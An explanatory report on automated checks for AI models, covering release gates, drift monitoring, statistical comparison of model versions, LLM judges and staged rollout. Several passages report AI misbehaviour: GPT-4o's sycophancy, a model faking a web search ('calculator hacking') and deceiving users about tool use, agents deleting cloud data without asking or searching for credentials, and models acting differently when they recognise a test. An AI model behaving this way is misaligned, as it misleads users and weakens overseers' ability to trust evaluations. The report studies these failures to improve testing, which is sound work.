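# Automated checkpoints for AI models: release gates, live monitoring and triggered review

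## What automated checkpoints do and how models fail silently

An automated checkpoint is a software check that can block an AI model, raise an alert about it or start a human review. Organisations run some of these checks before a model is released and others for as long as it is in use. They automate the checks partly because of volume. If a lender scores thousands of applications a day, its staff can review only a sample of the decisions, so software has to monitor the rest. However, AI models often fail without producing an error message, and a check can react only to what it measures.

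The rest of this report uses two invented systems as examples. The first is a lender's loan-default model. It takes an application (income, existing debts, years in the current job) and returns the probability that the applicant will fail to repay within twelve months. The lender declines anyone who scores above 10%. A year later, the lender knows whether each approved borrower repaid. That outcome is the *label*, the correct answer for the case.

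The other is an online shop's customer-service assistant. It runs on a language model, a system that writes text in reply to text. The assistant answers questions about deliveries and refunds, looks up orders and can pay out small refunds. Many different replies to the same question would be fine, and usually nobody records whether the reply a customer got was right.

### From training to retirement

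Google Cloud's *MLOps* is a guide to running machine learning systems, mainly predictive models, in production. It divides the work into eight steps: extracting, analysing and preparing the data, then training, evaluating, validating, serving and monitoring the model. Checkpoints can be added at several of these steps.

One checkpoint for the loan-default model runs before training. If the income column is missing from the new data, the automated pipeline stops and data scientists investigate. If every column is present but the values have changed a lot, Google Cloud recommends retraining the model.

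After training, a new or changed model must pass a check called the release gate before it serves users. Software runs the model on test data not used in training and compares its scores with those of the model now in service. The new model must score better overall and also perform acceptably on each *slice*, meaning a subgroup such as applicants from one region, because a good average can hide bad results for some subgroups. If the new model fails, the old one stays in service.

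Once the model is making real decisions, a live monitor checks its incoming data. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* describes the usual method. The software calculates a *baseline*, which is the distribution of a feature such as income in the training data. It then calculates the same distribution for recent applications and notifies someone if the difference between the two exceeds a threshold the user has set.

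A trigger is the rule that turns a reading into an action, such as a human review or a *rollback* to the previous version. In Microsoft's example, a retraining job starts automatically when accuracy falls below a threshold. The retrained model then goes back to the release gate, so a model spends most of its life repeating this cycle. Google Cloud's list has no step for retirement. A lender replacing the model for good would keep the old version for a while in case of a rollback, then switch it off along with its monitors.

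The shop's assistant has the same checkpoints, but its release gate checks different things. The shop probably pays a provider for access to a language model rather than training its own. It adds its own instructions, help pages and software tools, and a change to any of these is in effect a new release. The provider can also change the model without telling anyone. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) includes this in its classification of how AI systems fail in service. The release gate doesn't run in that case because the shop has released nothing, so only a live monitor could detect the change.

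### Control gateways and AI gateways

Some people call all of these checks "control gateways", but that isn't a standard term, and "gate" is more common. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), for instance, proposes gates at the data, training, deployment and monitoring stages. Each gate receives a set of measurements and returns a decision to pass, block or throttle, along with the value and threshold behind it. The paper describes the design but reports no results on how well it works.

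An *AI gateway*, by contrast, is a product that an organisation's requests to AI models pass through. IBM's *What is an AI gateway?* describes it as a central control point that hides the differences between providers and keeps access rules and usage records in one place. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway. It checks who is calling, whether that caller may use the requested model and whether the budget allows it. For some uses, it also blocks or masks personal data before a prompt leaves the company. In September 2026 it was handling roughly 200 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day across more than 100 models.

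These are mostly checks on requests, and a valid request can still get a wrong answer. Suppose the shop's assistant sits behind such a gateway and tells a customer that refunds are available for 90 days, when the real limit is 30. The caller has permission, the request is within budget and the message contains no personal data, so it goes through. The two meanings overlap in some products. Snowflake's *Gateway monitoring & A/B testing* describes a gateway with monitors for drift and model performance. A buyer therefore has to find out what a product measures, because very little can be told from its label.

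### Why a wrong answer can look healthy

If the server running the loan-default model runs out of memory, requests fail, the error rate jumps and an engineer gets a message within minutes. If a colleague instead changes the application form to record monthly income where the model expects annual income, the inputs are still valid numbers and the model still returns a probability between 0 and 1, as fast as before. But nearly every applicant now looks poor, and the lender turns away people who would have repaid.

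Nothing crashes in the second case because a model gives some output for any input in the right format. Whether the output is correct depends on facts outside the software, such as what the applicant really earns and whether they would repay. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, reports that the standard measures of software health (availability, speed and error rates) can all stay normal while predictions, fairness or safety get worse. Engineers call this a *silent failure*.

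Ordinary software can be silently wrong. One of Bajaj's examples is Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, whose false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Auditors treated its figures as true for years. The textbook chapter *ML Operations* therefore slightly overstates the contrast when it says that traditional software fails loudly and machine learning fails silently. Still, silent failure is harder to avoid with a learned model, because no written rule states the right answer for each case and the world the model learned from keeps changing.

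Silent failures can also come from measures meant to keep a service reliable. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a production system with a hard time limit on each answer. Under heavy load, the system skipped a step that gathered extra information and passed partial data to a simpler model. Speed, error rate and throughput looked fine, but without the extra information the decisions became more generic and were sometimes wrong.

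A team might respond by measuring the quality of the answers as well as the speed, but it has to choose the measure carefully. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on 30 long dialogues with GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old language model. The model's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in turns 81 to 100. Its "stability" score rose from 0.94 to 0.98 because its replies became more and more alike, so an alarm set to go off when stability drops would not have gone off. Current models may well hold up better over a long conversation, so the size of the fall isn't a guide to what the shop should expect, but a poorly chosen measure could miss a failure in any model.

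Bajaj reviewed 36 verifiable public incidents and classed 53% of them as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This is good evidence that silent failures happen, but not a reliable estimate of how common they are. It is one independent researcher's count, drawn from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings. A crash that engineers fix in an hour rarely ends up in court, which would raise the silent share. The count also misses silent failures that nobody has discovered, which would lower the share.

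One of Bajaj's cases closely resembles the shop's assistant. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. No part of the system compared the chatbot's statements with the real policy. Bajaj calls a failure like this *incidental* if an available measurement would have revealed it but nobody had set that measurement up. A *structural* failure is one that no available signal could reveal, so the organisation needs a new kind of evidence, such as people grading the answers. The Air Canada case looks incidental, and Bajaj also counts most of the failures in three of the six classes, including model drift, as incidental. That is fairly encouraging for automation, although a missing check is much easier to identify after a failure than before.

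### Data drift, concept drift and prediction drift

Many silent failures start with drift, a change in the statistical pattern of a model's inputs (*X*), its outputs, or how the two relate to the correct answers (*Y*). *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the standard definitions of the first two kinds of drift below.

- **Data drift** is a change in P(*X*), the distribution of the inputs. The lender starts advertising to students, and the typical applicant is suddenly younger and poorer. A student with a given income and given debts is exactly as likely to repay as before.
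- **Concept drift** is a change in P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of each correct answer given the inputs. Applications look the same as last year, but living costs have risen, and borrowers who used to default 4% of the time now default 7% of the time.
- **Prediction drift** is a change in the distribution of the model's outputs. Last month the model scored 12% of applicants above the lender's cut-off, and this month it is 20%.

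Prediction drift is easy to measure because it needs no labels, but as Naveed and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the model has got worse. The jump from 12% to 20% might come from the student campaign, in which case the model could be working correctly, or it might equally come from the monthly-income mistake.

Concept drift is harder to detect. The loan-default model is a fixed formula, so if the distribution of its inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of its outputs. In the example above, both the inputs and the scores look normal while the model understates the risk by almost half. Statistical drift tests that use only inputs and outputs can't detect this, however sensitive they are. Only the labels would reveal it, and the lender waits up to a year for those.

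The technical literature uses these terms inconsistently, as *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) notes, and so do the big vendors. Google Cloud's guide uses "concept drift" for a change in the inputs. In Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*, version 1 of the product uses "inference drift" for changed inputs, while version 2 tracks inputs and outputs separately. The Naveed review has also changed its terms. Its earlier version, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), called a shift in predictions "label drift". It is safest to ignore the name and check which two distributions a tool compares.

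### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a checkpoint works. The *detection rate* is the share of real faults it catches, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of healthy cases or periods it wrongly flags. Statisticians call them the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

Suppose the lender looks back over 400 weekly readings from its various models and finds that a model had a real fault in 20 of them. The monitor raised an alert for 16 of those 20, a detection rate of 80%. It also raised an alert for 19 of the 380 healthy readings, a false alarm rate of 5%. Staff therefore received 35 alerts, more than half of which were false alarms. When faults are rare, even a small false alarm rate produces a lot of wasted work. Raising the alert threshold would reduce this waste, but the monitor would usually miss more real faults.

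Both rates also depend on what counts as a fault. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) note that only some shifts in the data harm a model's performance, and they want a monitor to send alerts only for those. By that standard, an alert about the student campaign is a false alarm if the model still scores students correctly, even though the data did drift. Faults that nobody finds are also left out of the count, which makes the detection rate look better than it is.

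### What practitioners told NIST

People have to decide what counts as a fault and where to set the threshold, and there is little agreed guidance on either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) documented this in March 2026 in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on three virtual workshops held in April and May 2025 and a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The exact headcount is unclear because the report gives a total of over 250 participants, but its figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

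The report groups monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column below adds an example for the shop's assistant.

| Category | What it asks | Example for the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Compare a sample of refund answers with the written policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Track response times and failed requests |
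| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Track how often customers give up and ask for a person |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Look for messages that try to trick it into paying refunds |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | Check that replies include any notice the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Compare how different groups of customers fare over time |

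Conventional software monitoring mostly covers the operational row. The refund mistake belongs in the functionality row, where participants complained less about what to measure than how to measure it. They reported a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Some asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and said that organisations need thresholds for how far a system may deviate before a review or correction starts. One said it was unclear what to do with an anomaly once a monitor had found it. Other open questions included how to combine automated monitoring with human checking and whether re-evaluation should stop once an organisation withdraws a model.

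NIST's report collects opinions. The two smaller workshops were by invitation, and the quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. The report is a decent guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't show what share of organisations run models without a baseline or a threshold.

Of the participants' complaints, the lack of high-quality *ground truth* has the most serious consequences. Ground truth is the set of trusted correct answers used to judge a system, and the report cites research showing that labels after release are often late, expensive or unavailable. Without them, an organisation can't calculate accuracy on live cases, so it can't use a trigger of the kind Microsoft describes, which retrains the model when accuracy falls too low. The lender can wait for its borrowers to repay or default, but the shop has to pay someone to read a sample of conversations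 and decide which answers were right.

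## Testing a model before release

Before release, an organisation can measure a model's accuracy directly because it has cases with known answers, which it often lacks afterwards. The lender can test a new loan-default model on past borrowers who have repaid or defaulted, and the shop can write questions whose answers it knows. The release gate usually runs the quick checks first, including checks on the data, because scores from broken data are useless.

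Official guidance on testing language models is very new. NIST announced a first draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) built on that draft in July. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs that includes the US, the UK and the EU. The Network wrote it for outside evaluators, but most of it applies just as well to a company testing its own product.

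### Data, leakage and the model file

The first check should confirm that every column is present, incomes are numbers and ages fall within a plausible range. It should also compare typical values with earlier data, because monthly incomes entered as annual ones can each look plausible while dividing the median by twelve. *Autonomous Quality in AI Model Productization* (Shapira, 2022) describes how Intel's IT group, which put 500 models into use over a decade, does this. Intel checks the data again just before it reaches the model, because different teams often prepare the data and write the model. It also checks the training and test sets separately after splitting them.

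The next check is for leakage, which means that information about the test answers has got into the training data. Suppose the lender's records include the number of payment reminders sent to each borrower. A model trained on that column will do very well in testing, because borrowers get reminders after they miss payments. It will be useless on new applicants, who haven't had any reminders yet. The gate can look for any single column that predicts the outcome almost perfectly, and for applicants who appear in both the training and test sets. Training on older loans and testing on newer ones also helps.

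Leakage is harder to rule out for a language model, because the shop can't inspect the provider's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. A separate experiment found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions. Rewording can also make a question harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Still, a public exam score is weak evidence of how a model will handle the shop's customers. Questions that the shop writes itself and keeps private are a better test.

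The gate must then confirm that the model file being released is the one that was tested. A pass applies only to that exact file, and it is easy to deploy a different one. Software can compute a *hash*, a short code derived from the file's contents, at test time and again at release, and block the release if the two differ. The shop has no file to hash, so it must record the model version, the provider, its own prompts and settings, and the version of its code. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one has compressed it. The network suggests running a few questions first and investigating if the scores are far from the published ones.

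### Building the test suite

A test suite is a fixed collection of cases with a rule for scoring each one. Intel's pipeline tests individual pieces of code, the model on prepared data, and the whole product from end to end. The shop needs the same range. Its suite might contain ordinary questions from past conversations, refund requests on day 30 and day 31, attempts to talk the assistant into an improper payment, and full tasks in which the assistant looks up an order and pays out money. Every mistake a customer reports should become a new case.

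Teams tend to test whatever software can score easily. Checking whether a reply contains the right refund limit is much easier than checking whether an upset customer would understand it. The Network therefore wants evaluators to treat automated grading as a design decision and to ask each time whether it distorts what they meant to measure. It also recommends matching the statistic to the purpose. An average is fine for typical performance, but if one bad payment is expensive, the shop should also look at the worst results.

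The shop will probably adjust its prompts until the scores go up. If it does so using the same questions as the final test, that is another leak, and the final score will be too high. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand.

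People still need to read some of the transcripts. A model can fail because it put a correct answer in the wrong format, or pass because it found the answers online. It may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

Suppose the shop wants to move its assistant to a cheaper language model. The shop runs both the old and new models on 2,000 past requests for which staff have recorded the correct outcome (refund, no refund, or pass to a person). On 1,860 requests, both models are right or both are wrong. Only the new model is right on 60, and only the old one is right on 80.

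- Difference in accuracy: (60 − 80) / 2,000 = −1.0 points
- Standard error: √(60 + 80 − 20²/2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.59 points
- 95% interval: −1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.59, or about −2.2 to +0.2 points

The interval includes zero, so the drop is not statistically significant. A gate that releases any model "not significantly worse" than the old one would release this one. But the interval also includes a loss of 2.2 points. If the shop had set a maximum acceptable loss of 2 points beforehand, the new model would fail, because the data don't rule out a larger loss.

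The stricter rule is a *non-inferiority* test, and the 2 points are its *margin*. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the test for cases like this one, where the new model has another advantage, such as lower cost, and only has to avoid being meaningfully worse. The new model is assumed to be unacceptably worse and is released only if the evidence rules that out.

The weaker rule starts from the assumption that nothing is wrong, so a team could get its model released by testing it less. If the shop had used only 200 requests, with the new model alone right on 6 and the old one alone right on 12, the drop would be 3 points, but the interval would run from about −7.1 to +1.1 and the model would pass. With the same proportions on 2,000 requests, the drop would be clearly significant.

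Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how much the two rules can differ. In one example, the new model is really 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. This model passes the "not significantly worse" rule about 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule about 0.08% of the time.

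The shop has to fix the confidence level as well as the margin in advance, because someone who chose the level after seeing the results could make the model pass or fail. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at its lower end, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow 5%. At 5%, the shop's lower limit becomes −1.97 points and the new model just passes.

The shop has to choose the margin itself, because statistics can't determine how many extra errors the savings are worth. If the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, a 2-point loss means about 200 more wrong outcomes every day. Failing the test doesn't prove that the new model is bad, and the shop can collect more cases. With the same proportions, about 2,700 cases would have been enough to pass. If the true loss is 1 point, the shop would need about 5,500 cases for an 80% chance of passing.

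Some release gates require a new model to perform better than the old one. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes an early automated gate that could require an improvement of at least 2 points. Such a requirement makes sense for a lender whose old model works well and costs nothing extra to keep.

These calculations assume that both models run on the same cases. If the old model is right 90% of the time and the shop tests the new one on a different 2,000 requests, the margin of error grows from about 1.2 points to about 1.9. Some of the difference in their scores would also come from one set of requests being easier than the other.

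### Slices and repeated attempts

The lender also has to check each slice, which may contain few cases. If it divides 2,000 past loans evenly among ten regions, each region has 200. If the models disagree as often as in the shop's example, the margin of error in each region is about 3.7 points. The lender then can't rule out that the new model is more than 2 points worse in a region unless it performs clearly better there. The lender can gather more cases, combine regions or accept wider margins for small groups.

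Checking more slices makes the "not significantly worse" rule even weaker. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that lost 2.2 points on one slice, where the limit was 2.0, and improved on all the others. That rule released the model 92.7% of the time with one slice of 512 cases and 99.7% of the time with 32 slices. The rate rose because the usual correction for running many tests requires stronger evidence of harm from each. The non-inferiority rule released the model 2.6% of the time. The loss exceeded the limit by only 0.2 points, so those releases would have done little damage, but a rule should not become more lenient as the lender checks more groups.

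The non-inferiority rule doesn't need that correction. Every slice has to pass, so a harmful model gets through only if its bad slice passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, good models fail more often. When the same researchers tried their method on real images of handwritten digits, it rejected every new model, including some whose average accuracy was higher than the old model's. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and used a very cautious formula. At the 5% level, its margin of error with 36 images is about 41 points, so no model could have passed. The experiment shows that the old model stays in place when there is too little evidence, but it is little help in judging whether the method is practical for a real upgrade.

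Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad model will pass. In another of their simulations, 100 candidates were all slightly too bad to release, and each was given a test with a 5% error rate. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simpler remedy is to choose one candidate using development data, freeze it and test it once. If it fails, the old model stays in use, and a repaired version needs fresh test data.

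Small losses can also add up over several releases. A model that loses 1.5 points at each of five releases has lost 7.5 points without breaking a 2-point limit. The lender can prevent this by comparing each new model with a fixed older version as well as with the current one. The shop can't always keep its old model, because the provider may withdraw it. It then has to choose the best available replacement, even if that model fails the test.

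### Repeated runs and error bars for language models

Unlike the loan-default model, which always gives the same application the same score, a language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Running each test question only once can therefore miss a fault that many customers will encounter.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models answer questions that are easy for people. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related versions, and 18 models answered each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's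 GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

For one question, the consistency score is the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct. A model that is right on five of six runs has a single-try score of 83%, but its consistency score is 33% because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs exclude the wrong answer. Small differences between models therefore grow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure.

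Requiring sixteen out of sixteen is a harsh standard. If the top five models' errors had been spread evenly over all the questions, they would have scored about 60% given their single-try accuracy. They scored much higher because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, which a single run would also reveal. The other half came from questions that a model got right only some of the time. The shop needs repeated runs to find those reliably. It also needs several wordings, because the top models usually failed a family on just one of its four versions.

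The exact percentages don't apply to the shop. Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. They also didn't test whether people could answer all four versions correctly four times.

Repeated runs also narrow the error bars. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers. His example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models take separate tests, with one answer per problem, their scores have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Using the same problems for both models cuts this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each problem cuts it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that variation in answers was usually the larger source of noise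 in such comparisons, so repeating runs is often an easy way to get a more precise result.

But 200 questions asked ten times each are not 2,000 independent cases. If the shop's 200 questions leave out damaged parcels, repeating them won't show how the model handles those. Software that treats every answer as a separate case will produce error bars that are too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free tool for these calculations, warns that the correct ones can be more than three times as wide. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the standard errors in typical test pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small. If the shop's were 50% too small, its true margin of error would be 2.4 points instead of 1.2. The shop can avoid this by treating each question, with all its repeats and rewordings, as one unit. It can also run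 the old model against itself, since any difference must be noise.

### Calibrating an LLM judge

Paying people to grade thousands of the assistant's free-text replies for every release is expensive. Many teams instead use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's replies. The judge also makes mistakes, and they don't cancel out.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge model that accepts 90% of correct replies and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If an assistant is right 60% of the time, the judge will accept 0.9 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 66% of its replies. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, the judge will accept 84%. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore 6 points too high for the weaker assistant and 6 points too low for the stronger one, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 18.

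The shop can correct for this if it knows the judge's error rates. People grade a sample of replies, the judge grades the same ones, and the shop counts how often the judge accepts correct replies (its *sensitivity*) and rejects wrong ones (its *specificity*). The corrected accuracy is then:

(share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an approval rate of 84%, this gives (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.90, which is the true figure. In practice the error rates are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into the result. In one of the paper's examples, getting an interval less than 10 points wide took about 200 human-graded replies, even with unlimited grading by the judge. An interval of that width is narrow enough to detect a severe failure but far too wide to test a 2-point margin.

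A gate may only need to check whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this that allows for the judge's errors. Suppose the shop's limit is 10% wrong replies and it uses the same judge. The judge would reject 16% of the replies from an assistant exactly at the limit, so the share it rejects in the test must be below 16% by a safe margin. With 200 human-graded replies (20 of them wrong) and 10,000 graded only by the judge, the paper's formula puts the cut-off at about 12%. The assistant would need a true failure rate below about 4% to have an even chance of passing.

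The shop would do better here to ignore the judge and use only the 200 human grades, which would let it release an assistant that got up to about 6% of the sampled replies wrong. Feng and colleagues prove that a judge adds useful evidence only when it is accurate enough, and this one isn't. Thousands of automatic grades can be less useful than 200 human ones, even when they look much more convincing.

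Comparing two models with a judge is riskier still, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, made it look 12.7 points worse. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates made it look 33 points worse. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers and noticeably better on Qwen's, so the shared correction magnified the mistake. A different method, which used separate human grades for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points. Before a release, people should therefore grade replies from both the old and the new model. Reusing last year's calibration takes less work, but the new model may write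 in a style that the judge grades badly.

Judges grade better when they have a clear standard. RAND found that a single detailed grading guide worked better than more complicated set-ups. In several cases, this approach matched non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. The judge in *Humanity's First Exam* had a reference answer or a rubric for every question, and an audit by a second model found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been right. The audit didn't cover answers marked correct, so it didn't measure how often the judge accepted wrong answers, which is the more dangerous error for a release gate.

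### Overrides and the GPT-4o release

People sometimes want to override a gate's result. If the current model has a security hole, a manager may want to release its replacement even though it failed a check. A tester may want to hold back a model that passed. Either decision can be right, but the organisation should record the model version, the check, the measured value and its limit, who made the decision and why, and a deadline for reviewing it. Without that record, nobody can later work out whether overriding the gate led to better decisions than following it would have.

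OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how hard these decisions can be. GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

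Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests that could block a release, and a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions they called "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while.

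Despite a vague worry about the update, OpenAI released it because users in the trial had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

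The user trial was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for this update, and it believes this contributed to the problem, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The trial also measured thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the company's early view was that the combination caused the harm. A gate therefore has to test the finished model, even when each change has been tested carefully.

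A non-inferiority test wouldn't have helped, because it can only detect a decline in a quality that somebody measures. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. Other changes included giving more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, letting volunteers try a model before launch.

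The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the testers' vibe checks (Willison, 2025). With hindsight that is hard to dispute. But a tester who feels that something is slightly off may often be reacting to a harmless change of style, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often such worries had turned out to be groundless. Asking the tester for examples and turning them into a new test before anyone decides would be less disruptive than blocking every such release.

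## Releasing in stages and rolling back

A release gate tests only the cases somebody thought to include, and real customers will send others. A careful team therefore releases a new model gradually and keeps the old one ready to switch back to. The team can replay past requests through the new model, then give it live requests without using its answers (a *shadow run*), then let it answer a small share of customers (a *canary release*), and then raise that share in steps.

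*CARE* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a customer-service agent that learns from its own failures. Each new version first handles simulated cases, which software compiles from the latest written procedures and then freezes so that every candidate gets the same ones. Next, the system checks the resulting conversations for bad replies. A candidate that does well in both stages must then go through an online comparison with the current version before replacing it.

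### Replaying past conversations

The shop replays its traffic by taking last month's conversations, cutting each off just after a customer's message and having the new model write the next reply. It can then count known faults and look for new ones. This requires little beyond computing time and grading, and no customer sees the replies.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how well this predicts behaviour after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

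Among behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only categories of disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the typical error in the predicted rate at a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

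It was harder for replay to beat a much simpler forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast on 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. In 11 categories the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay was more accurate on 8 of them. A release decision depends on the categories that change, but nobody knows beforehand which they will be.

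The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. Engineers can fix such differences, but a small company may find it hard to copy its live system faithfully.

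Copying is harder when the model uses tools, because the shop can't let a model under test pay out real refunds. One solution, described in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), is to give the new model the tool results recorded in the original run and compare its conclusions with the old model's. This works until the new model looks up something the old one didn't. OpenAI instead has a second language model simulate the tool results, with help from the original run, a copy of the files as they were and a database of past results. A judge model asked to pick the real run out of a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without this help, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

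OpenAI used this method for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. The difference is too large to be due to sampling chance. However, flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, so Astra was worse in at least one respect despite the lower total.

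Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra may have behaved better than it would in real use. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model showed this awareness. The written reasoning may not reveal every case, but the result makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement.

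Replay is a poor way to find rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its version to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If the shop replays 5,000 conversations, a fault that affects one in 5,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing. Targeted tests, such as trying to talk the assistant into an improper payment, are better for finding rare failures.

Old traffic also has gaps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a log leaves out requests that users never made because the old system was slow, and difficult work that staff sent elsewhere. If the shop's staff have always taken over from the assistant when a customer gets angry, its logs will contain few angry customers. Each replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how the customer would have responded to that reply.

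### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new model receives a copy of each live request while the old model continues to answer. This tests the new model on live data, under the current load and with the real connections to other systems. It can reveal that the model is too slow at busy times, or that a live data feed supplies monthly income where the test data had annual income.

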